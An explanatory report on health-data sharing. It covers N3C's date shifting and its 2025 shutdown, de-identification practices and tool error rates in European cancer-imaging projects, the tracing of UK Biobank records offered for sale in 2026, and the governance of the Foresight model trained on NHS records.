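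Hong and colleagues describe about 50,000 conversion steps and mappings. Many are simple translations, such as matching a hospital's own name for a COVID test to a standard code. Others add information. When a hospital sends laboratory results without a unit, N3C infers the unit by comparing the values with those from other hospitals, then converts the results to a common unit. The pooled value then depends on N3C's inference as well as the hospital's data.

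N3C also cuts ZIP codes to three digits where most residents are American Indian or Alaska Native, to protect small communities. It deletes codes for "never events", which are grave errors such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, so a researcher who used the pooled records to estimate how often surgeons make such errors would get far too low a figure.

N3C logs these steps and can trace a pooled row back to the row the hospital sent, but it has much less information about what the hospital did before sending the data.

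### Hospitals that shifted their dates first

A limited data set may contain real dates, but N3C let hospitals alter them. *The N3C governance ecosystem* calls this "modest random date shifting" and presents it as one of several freedoms that encouraged hospitals to take part. With each submission, the hospital includes a manifest, a file that describes the submission and states the largest shift used. Researchers see this figure in a column called maxDateShift, beside a code that stands for the hospital. They don't know which hospital it is, so they can't ask how it chose the shifts.

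Dates in the limited data set are shifted for some hospitals, but N3C's documentation gives no count of them. Hong and colleagues refer to "a number of sites", and O'Neil and Deacy note that dates from most contributors are unshifted.

Figures from TriNetX, a commercial research network whose data format is one of the four N3C accepts, suggest that date shifting is common. Researchers looked for signs of it in the records of 71 US health care organisations and checked their findings with each one. They confirmed that 28 organisations (39%) shifted dates and 39 did not, but could not determine whether the other four did. About a quarter of the 28 shifted dates by at most 7 days, and about a fifth by up to 365 days.

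The network's notes on which organisations had shifted dates were not reliable. They conflicted with the patterns in the data at 22 of the 76 organisations the researchers began with, although the detection method was sometimes at fault. Routine check-ups gave the best clue. Americans rarely have one at the weekend, so a hospital that seems to do as many on Sundays as on Tuesdays has almost certainly shifted its dates. N3C's researchers could run the same check on any hospital whose manifest they doubt.

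Research programmes that shift dates centrally also use different rules. All of Us, an NIH programme that collects volunteers' health data, moves each participant's dates back by 1 to 365 days, according to its *Data Curation Questions*. The CONNECTS network of COVID-19 trials shifted each participant's dates by 0 to 364 days. Its teams documented and shared the method so that everyone would apply it the same way, as *Best practices for clinical trials data harmonization and sharing* describes.

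Some experts see little need to record date shifting. On a forum for OMOP users, Torok asked how to document it in *How to Record that ETL applied date shifting to obscure personal information*, where ETL is the step that loads hospital data into the common format. Christian Reich asked in reply why anyone needed to, since "The analytics work just the same."

Reich is right about the time between two events in one hospital's record. If the hospital moves both dates, t₁ and t₂, by the same number of days s, the shift cancels because (t₂ + s) − (t₁ + s) = t₂ − t₁. The shift still matters when the question depends on the calendar, such as which variant was circulating, or when the two dates come from different institutions.

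Researchers who use N3C can describe its date shifts differently from N3C itself. *More common than we thought*, a study of a connective-tissue disorder, describes dates in the de-identified tier as "uniformly shifted by up to ±180 days within each site". Hong and colleagues describe a separate random shift for each patient. If all of a hospital's dates moved together, a researcher could still work out which of its patients fell ill first, but could not do so if each patient had a separate shift.

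N3C studies often drop hospitals whose data do not suit the question. *Systematic identification of rare disease patients in electronic health records* started from a release with 21.7 million patients and removed hospitals that failed N3C's quality criteria. *Immune Priming and the Risk of COVID‐19* used seven contributors for its main analysis and repeated it on the four with the fullest records of influenza vaccination. A study that needs real dates can use maxDateShift to exclude hospitals that shift them. This reduces the number of patients, and the remaining hospitals may differ from those dropped.

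### A same-day move that becomes a 65-day gap

Suppose a patient leaves hospital A on 10 June 2021 and enters hospital B the same day. Hospital A moves this patient's dates back by 20 days before submitting them, and hospital B moves them forward by 45.

| | True date | Shift | Date in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves hospital A | 10 June 2021 | −20 days | 21 May 2021 |
| Enters hospital B | 10 June 2021 | +45 days | 25 July 2021 |
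| Gap | 0 days | | 65 days |

The pooled gap is the true gap plus the difference between the two shifts: 0 + 45 − (−20) = 65 days.

A developer now trains a model to predict whether patients return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. With the true dates, the developer would either count this patient as a readmission or, more carefully, treat the two stays as one because the patient was probably transferred. But the patient seems to have been out of hospital for two months in the pooled data, so the model learns that someone with these test results was well enough to go home.

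The error varies from patient to patient. If each hospital shifts each patient's dates by its own random whole number of days, from −180 to +180, only about 8% of same-day moves from hospital A to hospital B will still appear as readmissions within 30 days. In about 42%, the gap will look longer than 30 days, and in the other 50%, the patient will seem to enter hospital B before leaving hospital A. An analyst might notice those impossible sequences, but the 65-day gap looks ordinary.

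The errors affect only patients who change hospitals, many of whom may have moved because they needed specialist care. Patients who return to the same hospital keep the correct gap between dates, because both dates shift by the same amount. The model would probably underestimate the risk for patients who change hospitals. Testing it on other records from the same pool might not reveal the problem, because those records would contain the same errors.

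N3C can connect one person's records across hospitals. Hospitals that choose to take part send scrambled identifiers, called tokens, to the Regenstrief Institute (2022), an "honest broker" that can match tokens belonging to the same person without learning the name. Researchers can use the broker's links to outside sources, such as Medicare claims and death records, only alongside the limited data set. N3C does not shift dates in that tier, but any shift made by the hospital remains. If a hospital had moved a patient's dates back by 20 days, the stay would appear 20 days before the matching Medicare claim.

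To prevent the 65-day error, each hospital would have to declare more than the size of its largest shift:

- whether it uses one shift for each patient, each stay or the whole hospital
- whether a patient keeps the same shift in later submissions
- whether any other hospital applies the same shift to the same person.

Suppose hospital A declares that it shifts each patient's dates by up to 30 days, and hospital B by up to 60, with each hospital choosing its shifts independently. The developer then knows that the time between a date from A and a date from B could be wrong by as much as 90 days, and can leave such pairs out.

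These declarations would prevent the false label, but the developer could recover the true gap only by knowing each patient's exact shift, and disclosing the shifts would undo the protection. A better solution is for both hospitals to send true dates and for N3C to apply one shift to each linked person. Hospitals would have to trust N3C with the real dates, and some evidently preferred not to.

### What the 2025 shutdown cost

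N3C went offline on 27 September 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services was consolidating its contracts for technology platforms, and NCATS had to renegotiate payment. According to NCATS's guide, the closure did not reflect any concern about N3C itself. Staff backed up 80 terabytes of data during the government shutdown that followed. Apart from 12 days in December, the platform stayed closed to researchers for five months. It reopened on 2 March 2026, according to Case Western Reserve University's *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened*.

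The January session of NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (2026) listed what was not restored, including more than 190 earlier releases of the data. NCATS has archived these, but researchers can open only releases 192 and 197. The rare-disease study used release 154, so an outside team could not currently repeat it on the same data. Records of requests to download results made from late 2024 onwards are also unavailable. These records show what left the secure environment and why, so an investigator would have trouble finding out what a project exported in early 2025.

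The N3C pool shrank from more than 23.5 million patients in the April 2025 release, according to *Understanding Comorbidities in Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, to just over 19.8 million in the December 2025 release, according to *More common than we thought*. Sidky reports that 96 contributors signed the original transfer agreement but only 76 signed the extension, which probably explains most of the drop. N3C stopped accepting COVID data in October 2025, so the COVID collection will not grow again.

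Institutions that want to contribute to the broader programme must sign new agreements, which renew automatically. The new collection will cover any patient with at least two visits 30 or more days apart, whatever the disease. A hospital can let the Data Access Committee decide on every request, prohibit certain categories of use, or review projects one by one. Under the last option, it has 30 days to object, and not responding counts as approval, according to the April session of NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (2026).

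The 30-day rule keeps projects moving, but a hospital may have "approved" a project that nobody there has read about. Anyone who relies on the approval later would need to know whether the hospital agreed or failed to reply.

NCATS is also dividing the work between contractors. Previously, one platform, supplied by the software company Palantir, held both hospitals' raw files and researchers' analyses. In the new design, Axle Informatics receives and converts the files in a separate system, Regenstrief links records, and researchers see only processed data on Palantir's platform. This makes N3C less dependent on any one contract.

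Recruitment seems slow. NCATS's July roadmap lists five signed transfer agreements in the phase planned for autumn and winter 2026. On 30 October the N3C team presented ORBIT, its new system for registering users and managing access, according to NCATS's *N3C Community Forum*.

### Five European projects under one law

N3C's differences between hospitals arose partly because HIPAA offers several routes. European researchers share one regulation, the GDPR, but they have not settled on one method. *Data infrastructures for AI in medical imaging* (Kondylakis, Kalokyri and colleagues, 2023) compared five EU-funded projects that collected cancer scans and clinical data for AI. The projects worked together and shared their experience but made different choices.

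| Project | Cancers | Where the data sit | Treatment of identities | Format for clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIMELEON | Lung, breast, prostate, colorectal | Hospitals and a central store | Pseudonymised for checking, then anonymised | OMOP |
| EuCanImage | Liver, breast, colorectal | Hospitals and a central store | Pseudonymised | ICGC ARGO |
| INCISIVE | Lung, breast, prostate, colorectal | Mainly at the hospitals | Pseudonymised | FHIR |
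| ProCAncer-I | Prostate | Central store | Anonymised | OMOP |
| PRIMAGE | Two childhood cancers | Central store | Pseudonymised | OMOP |

CHAIMELEON found that hospital ethics committees were usually more willing to approve a project if it received anonymised data, and some hospitals did not want responsibility for personal data on a system they did not run. But a hospital that has destroyed the link between records and patients' identities cannot remove a patient who withdraws, add next year's scan to the same record or warn a patient about an unexpected finding. INCISIVE kept the link, mainly so that hospitals could correct faulty files. Its team noted that the GDPR allows research on personal data with suitable safeguards.

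As a compromise, CHAIMELEON anonymised records late. The hospital first pseudonymises the record but keeps the real dates, so that data checkers can ask about anything that looks wrong. Once the record is complete, with at least 12 months of follow-up, the project gives the patient a new code, keeps no link to the old one, shifts the dates and sends the record to the central store. ProCAncer-I let each partner use whichever de-identification tool it preferred, then ran one common tool over everything. That tool can catch identifiers that a partner missed but cannot restore fields that a partner deleted.

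Published descriptions do not always make clear whether a project anonymised or pseudonymised its data. Kondylakis and colleagues describe PRIMAGE's store as holding "completely anonymized data" in one place and pseudonymised data in another, and their accounts of EuCanImage and INCISIVE have the same inconsistency. Someone who wanted to combine these collections would have to ask each project whether a key linking records to patients still existed.

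The effort to join them became EUCAIM, the European platform for cancer images, which began in 2023. It keeps some data in a central store and the rest at local nodes, as Kondylakis and colleagues had recommended. Its second round of coding leaves no link to the patient, which brings pseudonymised collections closer to the anonymised ones.

This treats identities more uniformly, but only by matching the most heavily altered data. EUCAIM can remove the link from INCISIVE's records but cannot recreate one for ProCAncer-I's patients. If a hospital contributed the same man's prostate scans to both CHAIMELEON and ProCAncer-I, he could therefore appear in the joined collection twice, with no shared code to show it. If one copy were used to train a model and the other to test it, the model would look more accurate than it is.

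### How often de-identification tools fail

Pooling also exposes patients to the weakest de-identification tool that any contributor uses. The best public comparison of these tools for scans is the MIDI-B challenge, held in 2024 with results published in 2025. The organisers planted invented identifiers in real image files and gave teams a test set covering 322 patients. Software from the ten teams that finished performed between 97.91% and 99.93% of the required actions correctly.

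The tools' error rates ranged from about one in 48 actions to one in 1,400. One patient's scan can consist of hundreds of files, each with many fields, so even a low error rate may leave some identifiers in place. However, some of the errors were unnecessary deletions rather than leaks, because the tools also had to keep useful fields. If hospitals that used all ten tools between them pooled their scans, the pool would contain both kinds of error, in proportions that varied by hospital.

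Written notes are harder to de-identify, especially for a tool that was not trained on notes from that hospital. In a 2019 study by Xi Yang and colleagues at the University of Florida, a tool trained on a public collection of notes scored 0.955 out of 1 on notes from the same collection but 0.857 on the university's own. Adapting it with local notes raised the latter score to 0.929.

Newer models do much better, as the score of 0.996 on Stanford's radiology reports shows, but tools that hospitals buy off the shelf can still perform poorly. Prakash and colleagues also tested several commercial cloud services on reports from the University of Pennsylvania that contained invented identifiers. The services scored between 0.632 and 0.754, while the researchers' own model scored 0.960. A tool loses points for removing harmless words as well as for missing identifiers, so these scores overstate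 the leakage.

N3C reduces this risk by giving researchers coded findings that software has extracted from notes. Projects that need the full text can't use this approach. It would be sensible for each contributing hospital to have staff label a few hundred of its own notes by hand, run the tool on them and send the results with the data.

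## Tracing UK Biobank records offered for sale in 2026

In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site were offering UK Biobank participants' records. N3C lets researchers take only aggregate results off its platform. UK Biobank had much the same rule, but nobody checked the files before researchers exported them.

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and lifestyle, gave biological samples, and agreed that researchers around the world could use their data, including linked health records, for health research in the public interest. Every institution that uses the data signs a data use agreement, which UK Biobank calls a Material Transfer Agreement, that forbids it to sell the data or pass them to anyone unauthorised.

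Most of the known facts come from a June report by an Oversight Committee that the charity's board set up (UK Biobank, 2026). The committee was not independent. Its members included the chair of the committee that reviews researchers' applications, and its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel. It did bring in an unnamed outside risk expert, and it acknowledged that it could not establish several things.

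### A tip-off and 160 listings

On 14 April, an anonymous researcher, whom UK Biobank presumes to be in China, emailed to say that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for sales between individuals. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either summary statistics that anyone could download free from public websites or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

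UK Biobank was already paying a contractor to monitor the internet and the dark web for its data. The outside expert noted that none of the charity's controls had detected the listings, and that UK Biobank might not have found out about them without the email.

By 17 April, UK Biobank had written to three Chinese institutions and notified the UK data protection regulator, the ICO. UK Biobank told the government on 20 April. Alibaba then removed the listings and set up keyword searches to catch new ones. On 23 April, a minister informed the House of Commons, and UK Biobank closed its research platform to all users, which cut off analyses that were still running.

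### How a screenshot leads back to a project

UK Biobank gives each participant a master identifier, which it never shares. Researchers on each approved project get their own set of codes instead, so the same person has a different code in every project. The invented codes below show an example.

| | Code in project A | Code in project B | Code in project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 4418207 | 2093316 | 7750142 |
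| Participant 2 | 1362095 | 8827461 | 3304978 |

The codes were meant to hide people's identities, but they also label each project's copy of the data. If a seller's screenshot shows rows for codes 4418207 and 1362095, UK Biobank can search its lists and find both in project A. It can then check whether the ages, diagnoses or measurements beside each code match its own records for those two people.

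One code is weak evidence of which project the records came from, because the same number may stand for somebody else in another project. If each project used 500,000 codes drawn at random from the nine million seven-digit numbers, any given code would have a 1 in 18 chance of appearing in an unrelated project's list. UK Biobank supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects before mid-2024, so a single code would appear in over 200 lists by chance. But the chance that some unrelated project's list contains all of ten codes would be about 4,000 × (1/18)¹⁰, or one in a billion, so a screenshot with ten legible rows would be enough to identify the project.

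The method fails if the seller deletes or renumbers the codes. UK Biobank could still recognise its participants from the other values in the rows, but many projects hold the same values, so these would not show which project the records came from. The choice of fields might narrow the search a little. It would have helped more before 2016–17, when projects received specific datasets for a question stated in advance. After that, UK Biobank also began to release broad datasets for exploratory work.

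### Four instances

The listing in the tip-off offered tables on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes from health records. Staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots showing some rows and a few fields. Analysts matched the screenshots to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's principal investigator then reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had confessed to logging in with a registered colleague's credentials, exporting the data and putting them up for sale.

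A second listing advertised code for extracting protein measurements, and its picture showed participants' ID codes. Those ID codes belonged to a project run by Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The principal investigator in Beijing contacted the seller, examined the seller's dataset and replied that it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank asked for a copy, and its analysts agreed that it was not. The dataset had gone to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

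So the picture pointed to Beijing, but the file pointed to Shanghai. The seller may have had data from both projects, or may have copied the picture from somewhere else. UK Biobank has no clear explanation. It banned the Beijing hospital and its partner, said it might reconsider once the investigation ended, and wrote to the Shanghai hospital and its collaborators.

The third listing gave too little detail to identify any project, so UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract from the seller. It contained a few health outcomes, and its rows matched a project at Tongji Hospital. The principal investigator blamed a temporary employee, again unregistered, who had gained access through a registered researcher's account. The hospital inspected the storage devices this person had used and reported finding no other UK Biobank data.

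A fourth case began on 25 April, after the news broke, when another anonymous informant alleged that MUMDATA, a Chinese company that provides data analysis and training, was using participants' records without authorisation. The informant supplied chat records and a sample dataset, which UK Biobank could not conclusively link to any project, but a screenshot in MUMDATA's public training materials matched a project at Soochow University. UK Biobank told the university to have the data removed and to explain its relationship with the company.

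### What the codes could not show

In the first three cases, matching identified at least one approved project. UK Biobank therefore had an institution under contract that it could question and ban. Ten matching rows would have been much stronger evidence than a seller's denial.

Matching could not identify the person responsible. In the two cases with a named culprit, the name came from the principal investigator, who had an interest in the outcome. The committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on such accounts and had little chance to verify them. A junior colleague may well have acted alone, as both hospitals reported, but the codes would be the same if a registered researcher had sold the data and blamed somebody else.

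Computer logs can be checked, but they record which account was used, not who used it. If the postgraduate logged in as a colleague, the log would show the colleague's account, though it might also show an unfamiliar device or a login at an unusual hour. UK Biobank has obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 from the company that runs its platform, and has warned that they may be incomplete.

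People who borrow someone else's account also skip the checks that UK Biobank makes before granting access. It confirms that each researcher belongs to a recognised institution, searches sanctions lists and requires training. UK Biobank has since added multi-factor authentication, which usually requires a one-time code as well as a password. This should stop a thief who has only the password, but a researcher can still share the code with a colleague.

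The codes also do not establish how the data got out. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people altered data on its platform and then exported it. For the Second Xiangya Hospital, it bases this on a confession relayed by the principal investigator. But that project had run for several years and also held data it had downloaded earlier, which presumably carried the same codes as the data on the platform. For the Beijing and Shanghai projects, nobody has come forward to describe an export.

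The largest gap in the evidence is whether anyone bought the data. No sales are known, and UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that the organisation had been "advised that no sales had been made". But Xianyu only advertises goods, and its sellers deliver data by other means, so a sale agreed in a private chat might leave no trace there. Some listings mentioned Quark, Alibaba's online storage service. UK Biobank's contractor obtained one participant-level dataset and the Beijing hospital examined another, so the sellers were able to deliver data. The committee did not know who the sellers were or what motivated them.

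### Why files could still leave the platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, they downloaded copies of its coded data to their own computers. Their contract required them to keep the data secure and delete them at the end of the project, which usually lasted three years. According to the committee, modern secure research environments did not yet exist.

Whole genomes were too large to send out, so in 2021 UK Biobank opened the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where researchers could analyse the genomes without downloading them. Other data remained available for download. In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data, and by the end of August the platform's supplier had marked all of UK Biobank's own files as non-downloadable in thousands of existing workspaces.

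The platform blocked downloads only of the files that UK Biobank had supplied. Researchers could still download any file they had made themselves, because journals expect summary statistics and other results with a paper. The platform could not distinguish these results from individual participants' records, so a researcher could open an original file, change it, save it under a new name and download it as a result. Training and policy forbade this, but no technical check prevented it.

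The risk was known before the tip-off. A month earlier, in March 2026, the campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking". In 2025, UK Biobank had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep records from family doctors off the platform until it had such checks. It had begun to buy an automated system, but in the meantime it did not apply the same condition to its existing data.

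UK Biobank also described its arrangements in terms of the Five Safes, listing the review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs". This review is reasonable, but it happens after the files have left UK Biobank and covers only what researchers choose to publish, so it is unlikely to detect a sale of the data.

UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed the platform, so 80 checkers would mean one for roughly every 360 users. The automated system is meant to sort files first so that people have fewer to check. The estimate explains why UK Biobank waited for software, though a smaller team could have checked a sample, or only files with hundreds of thousands of rows.

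UK Biobank's first idea after the incident was to limit the size of exported files, with daily monitoring. It hoped to reopen in early May, a date the committee later called unrealistic. File size is a poor guide to content, because a table with ten short fields for every participant might take up 20 or 30 megabytes, while the legitimate results of a genome-wide study, with millions of rows of statistics, can be several times larger.

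### Copies already outside

An output check does not cover data that researchers downloaded in earlier years. UK Biobank's approximate figures show how many institutions and projects are involved. The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Institutions allowed to download before the platform became the default | 1,500 |
| Institutions whose agreements have ended but that have not confirmed deletion | 700 |
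| Institutions with an exemption from the download ban | 200 |
| Projects still under way in April 2026 with downloaded data | 1,200 |

An institution may have deleted the data without confirming it, or signed a confirmation while a copy survives on an old laptop. The agreement allows UK Biobank to audit institutions, and the committee now wants it to do so, starting where the risk is greatest. The remaining projects should finish by April 2027, and most exemptions run to the end of 2026.

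Some leaks from these copies are accidents. Journals often ask researchers to publish their analysis code, and people who upload it to sites such as GitHub sometimes include the data by mistake. UK Biobank confirmed in March that this had happened dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). UK Biobank pursues such cases, but others may already have copied the files. Matching codes would identify the project a copy came from but not the people who now have it.

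### Could a buyer identify a participant?

The chair of the Oversight Committee assured participants that the data given to researchers contain no names or health service numbers, "nor any indirectly identifiable information". A footnote gives rare occupations and free text from clinical notes as examples. UK Biobank does remove these. It also withholds the hospital where a participant was treated and any date that would reveal an exact date of birth. By default, it blurs faces in brain scans.

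But many quasi-identifiers remain. The minister told the Commons that the data could include gender, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). The first listing also offered diagnosis codes. UK Biobank explains in the annex on de-identification that researchers can request a participant's location to within a one-kilometre square, or ten kilometres in thinly populated areas, and acknowledges that genetic sequences are unique to each person.

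UK Biobank participants were aged 40 to 69 when they joined, so they were born in about 400 different months. Month of birth and sex together divide the 500,000 participants into roughly 800 groups of around 600 people each. If an attacker also knows that the person has an illness that affects one participant in 1,000, on average fewer than one other person in the group will have it. Even without the illness, knowing which one-kilometre square the person lives in would often be enough to identify them.

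The attacker would also have to know that the person joined UK Biobank, because otherwise the match might be a stranger with the same details. Most buyers would probably want the data to write research papers, not to look up individuals. The risk to a typical participant therefore seems low. But the chair's assurance is true only if "indirectly identifiable information" means the few items in the footnote. Elsewhere in the same report, the committee names rare diseases and remote postcodes as reasons to study the risk again.

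At least one participant has been re-identified, in a case reported by the Guardian in which the person's record was found in the data. UK Biobank replied that the participant had actively cooperated, and that in 14 years it knew of nobody identified without such help.

The reply is relevant because a participant who supplies personal details gives the searcher a large advantage over a stranger. It is incomplete because a relative, employer or insurer may already know some of the same details. UK Biobank's count, like counts of published attacks, includes only the cases that came to light.

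UK Biobank argues that the practical risk from genetic data is small because an attacker would need a second sequence from the same person with a name attached. It nevertheless advises participants to be careful about joining other large genetic databases, which could contain such a sequence.

### Nine recommendations and two enquiries

The board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. UK Biobank is to:

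1. report serious incidents to a board committee within 24 hours
2. be able to contact every participant on the same day
3. commission an outside review of its security
4. review how it grants access, including tougher penalties
5. set up its own security team to look for misuse
6. get old downloads deleted and audit the results
7. stop participants' records from leaving the platform, first with manual checks and then with software
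8. commission research into re-identification, together with other research databases
9. decide how much risk of data loss the board will accept.

The deletion audits and the output check address the ways data have leaked. None of the nine mentions shared accounts, although two of the three Xianyu cases reportedly depended on one. The reviews of access and monitoring could, and probably should, cover shared accounts.

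The eighth recommendation also covers trained AI models, because the committee saw a reasonable prospect that a model's weights could be used to reproduce participants' records.

The full board did not hear about the incident until a week after the tip-off. UK Biobank published a statement on its website when the minister spoke, but it did not start emailing participants until five days later, and it sent the last letters on 7 May. Many participants learned of the sale from the news, which the committee identified as the strongest cause of dissatisfaction. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Earlier press coverage of Chinese researchers' access had led to 166 withdrawals, so the sale does not seem to have caused large numbers of participants to withdraw.

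The ICO put questions to UK Biobank about the incident, and the charity answered by the deadline of 5 May. Separately, the ICO's criminal investigators are looking into whether a third party, not UK Biobank, broke section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them. The ICO may struggle to enforce British law against a student in China, even if it knows the student's name.

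In *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, the Health Research Authority welcomed the closure of the platform and attributed the problem to people who had operated outside the agreed rules. That is correct but incomplete, because the platform relied on users to follow a rule that it could have enforced. On 2 July, the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which gives guidance to holders of genetic data. The guidance is based on the Five Safes, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

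### Reopening in stages

After missing its May date, UK Biobank planned to reopen its platform in phases from September. *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set out three conditions. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each institution had to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of old data. The last condition gives UK Biobank some leverage over the 700 institutions that have not confirmed deletion, at least those that still want access.

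The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security firm had cleared it and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the data suppliers, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By 26 November, the University of Manchester was telling its researchers that the dataset was reopening in stages. Its *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited them to a briefing on 16 December about what they could take off the platform.

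Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that when they returned, they would at first be unable to download results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. The committee's timetable schedules the software that judges each file for April to June 2027, so early 2027 may be optimistic. UK Biobank has stopped taking applications for new projects and expects to release no new data until the first half of 2027.

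The closure disrupted the work of researchers who had done nothing wrong. Some wrote to UK Biobank to say they could no longer meet thesis deadlines or finish conference papers and funded projects on time. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months and did not charge for storage while the platform was shut. These measures will help some researchers more than others, because a doctoral student whose funding ended in the summer still lost funded working time.

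### Open data and oversight after approval

UK Biobank has long argued for sharing data widely. Staff made the case in *The advantages of UK Biobank's open-access strategy for health research* (Conroy, Sellors and colleagues), and Collins repeated it in his message to participants. He wrote that the data had led to thousands of discoveries since 2012 and that scientists around the world could make discoveries not otherwise possible. Participants also agreed to wide sharing when they joined, under consent terms that treated researchers equally whether they were British or foreign, and whether they worked for companies or universities.

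On this view, a few thefts are a reason to improve the platform, not to restrict who may use it. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the most important change was blocking downloads of participants' records, because it dealt with a weakness "built on trust". If the records cannot leave the platform, UK Biobank can be generous about who may view them.

Others think a better platform is not enough. A commentary in Nature, excerpted in the Open Access Tracking Project's *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), supports remote analysis but warns that it cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users. It calls for an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and proportionate penalties. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, want oversight to continue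 after approval, for as long as anyone uses the data. They do not object to sharing, commercial use or international projects as such, and would keep the existing review of applications.

The failures came after UK Biobank had vetted the hospitals and registered the researchers. Its main check on approved projects was an annual report in which the institution declared that everyone with access was correctly registered. The committee described these declarations as a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, although institutions made them only once a year. A principal investigator could sign the report in good faith without knowing that a student had a colleague's password.

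The incident gives less support to restricting access by country. People share accounts in British universities too, and data can be exported from any country if nobody checks. Distance made it harder to respond, since UK Biobank needed a Chinese law firm, Alibaba and two governments to get the listings removed, and it had to accept the hospitals' explanations of what had happened. This is a reason to collect better evidence before something goes wrong, because it is so hard to collect abroad afterwards.

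An international agreement of the kind proposed in Nature would take years. UK Biobank could take simpler steps now, such as sending each registered researcher a monthly list of log-ins and exports from their account, with a copy to the principal investigator. This would not stop two colleagues who agreed to share a password, but it would have given the hospitals an earlier chance to notice, and it would make it harder for an account's owner to claim they didn't know how it was used.

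## Training the Foresight model on NHS records

Researchers trained Foresight, an AI model, on the de-identified records of about 57 million people. They did this inside the secure research environment of NHS England, which runs the health service in England. The data included records from family doctors (GPs) that the NHS had collected for research on COVID-19, and doctors' bodies said they had not known about the training. The dispute is about how researchers used the records. Nobody has reported that the records left the environment, whereas UK Biobank's records left its platform without permission.

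### Predicting the next medical event

Foresight works much like a language model, but it predicts the next event in a patient's medical history instead of the next word in a text. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London built it. They trained the first version on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, according to their slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025). Five clinicians tested that version on simulated patients, as *Foresight* (2022) describes.

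In *Foresight-SDE*, Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues describe the national version, which turns each patient's record into a sequence of codes from a vocabulary of about 40,000 diagnoses, operations, medicines and other events. An invented example is type 2 diabetes, metformin, positive COVID-19 test, hospital admission. Given the first three codes, the model assigns every code in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of "hospital admission".

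A trained model of this kind can estimate a risk by generating many possible futures for one patient. If 30 of 1,000 futures include a heart attack within a year, the estimate is 3%. The same model can also estimate the risk of stroke or depression, or next winter's demand for beds. This range of uses was the project's main attraction, but it later made it hard to say that the project was only about COVID-19.

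Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that helps researchers get access to health data, lists the project in a public register. The entry, HDR UK's *Foresight*, lists 29 datasets covering hospital care, COVID-19 tests and vaccinations, dispensed medicines, maternity care, mental health, heart and stroke audits, and deaths. One of them is the GP dataset that the NHS set up during the pandemic. According to medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it holds the coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out of sharing it.

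Published figures for the size of the training data differ. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives 57 million people and over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, or roughly 175 events per person. Ellershaw and colleagues give 51 million people and 13 billion events, or roughly 255 per person. Richard Dobson, who co-leads the research, called the data "broad but shallow" because they lacked clinicians' notes, blood results and scans (King's College London, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, 2025).

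In August 2026 the team published a preprint. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which strongly criticises the project, quotes the preprint at length and puts the number of patients at 55 million. By the time NHS England stopped access, the team had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set. The team had also predicted direct and indirect outcomes of COVID-19 for a separate test set and calculated how accurate the predictions were. But it had not yet asked NHS England to check those results for release, so no figures for the model's accuracy are public.

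medConfidential asks what the public claims about Foresight rested on. The press release of May 2025 mostly said what the model "could" do, which needs little evidence. The NHS England case study went further and said that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", which is hard to defend when nobody outside the project had seen a checked result.

### Who approved what

In data protection law, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Each GP practice is the controller of its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). The NHS collected copies of those records for the pandemic dataset. It then let a consortium of universities use the copies, along with many other datasets, under one agreement for research on COVID-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of HDR UK, brought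 the consortium together.

Parallel Parliament's *NHS* and *Medical Records* reproduce written answers to the House of Lords that describe the approvals. Together with the register entry, these answers show that nobody outside the consortium and NHS England examined Foresight itself.

| Subject of the decision | Who gave approval or advice | When |
|---|---|---|
| The consortium's agreement | NHS Digital's independent advisers on data release | Eight reviews, June 2020 to November 2022 |
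| The consortium's agreement | The GP profession's advisory group | June 2020 and July 2021 |
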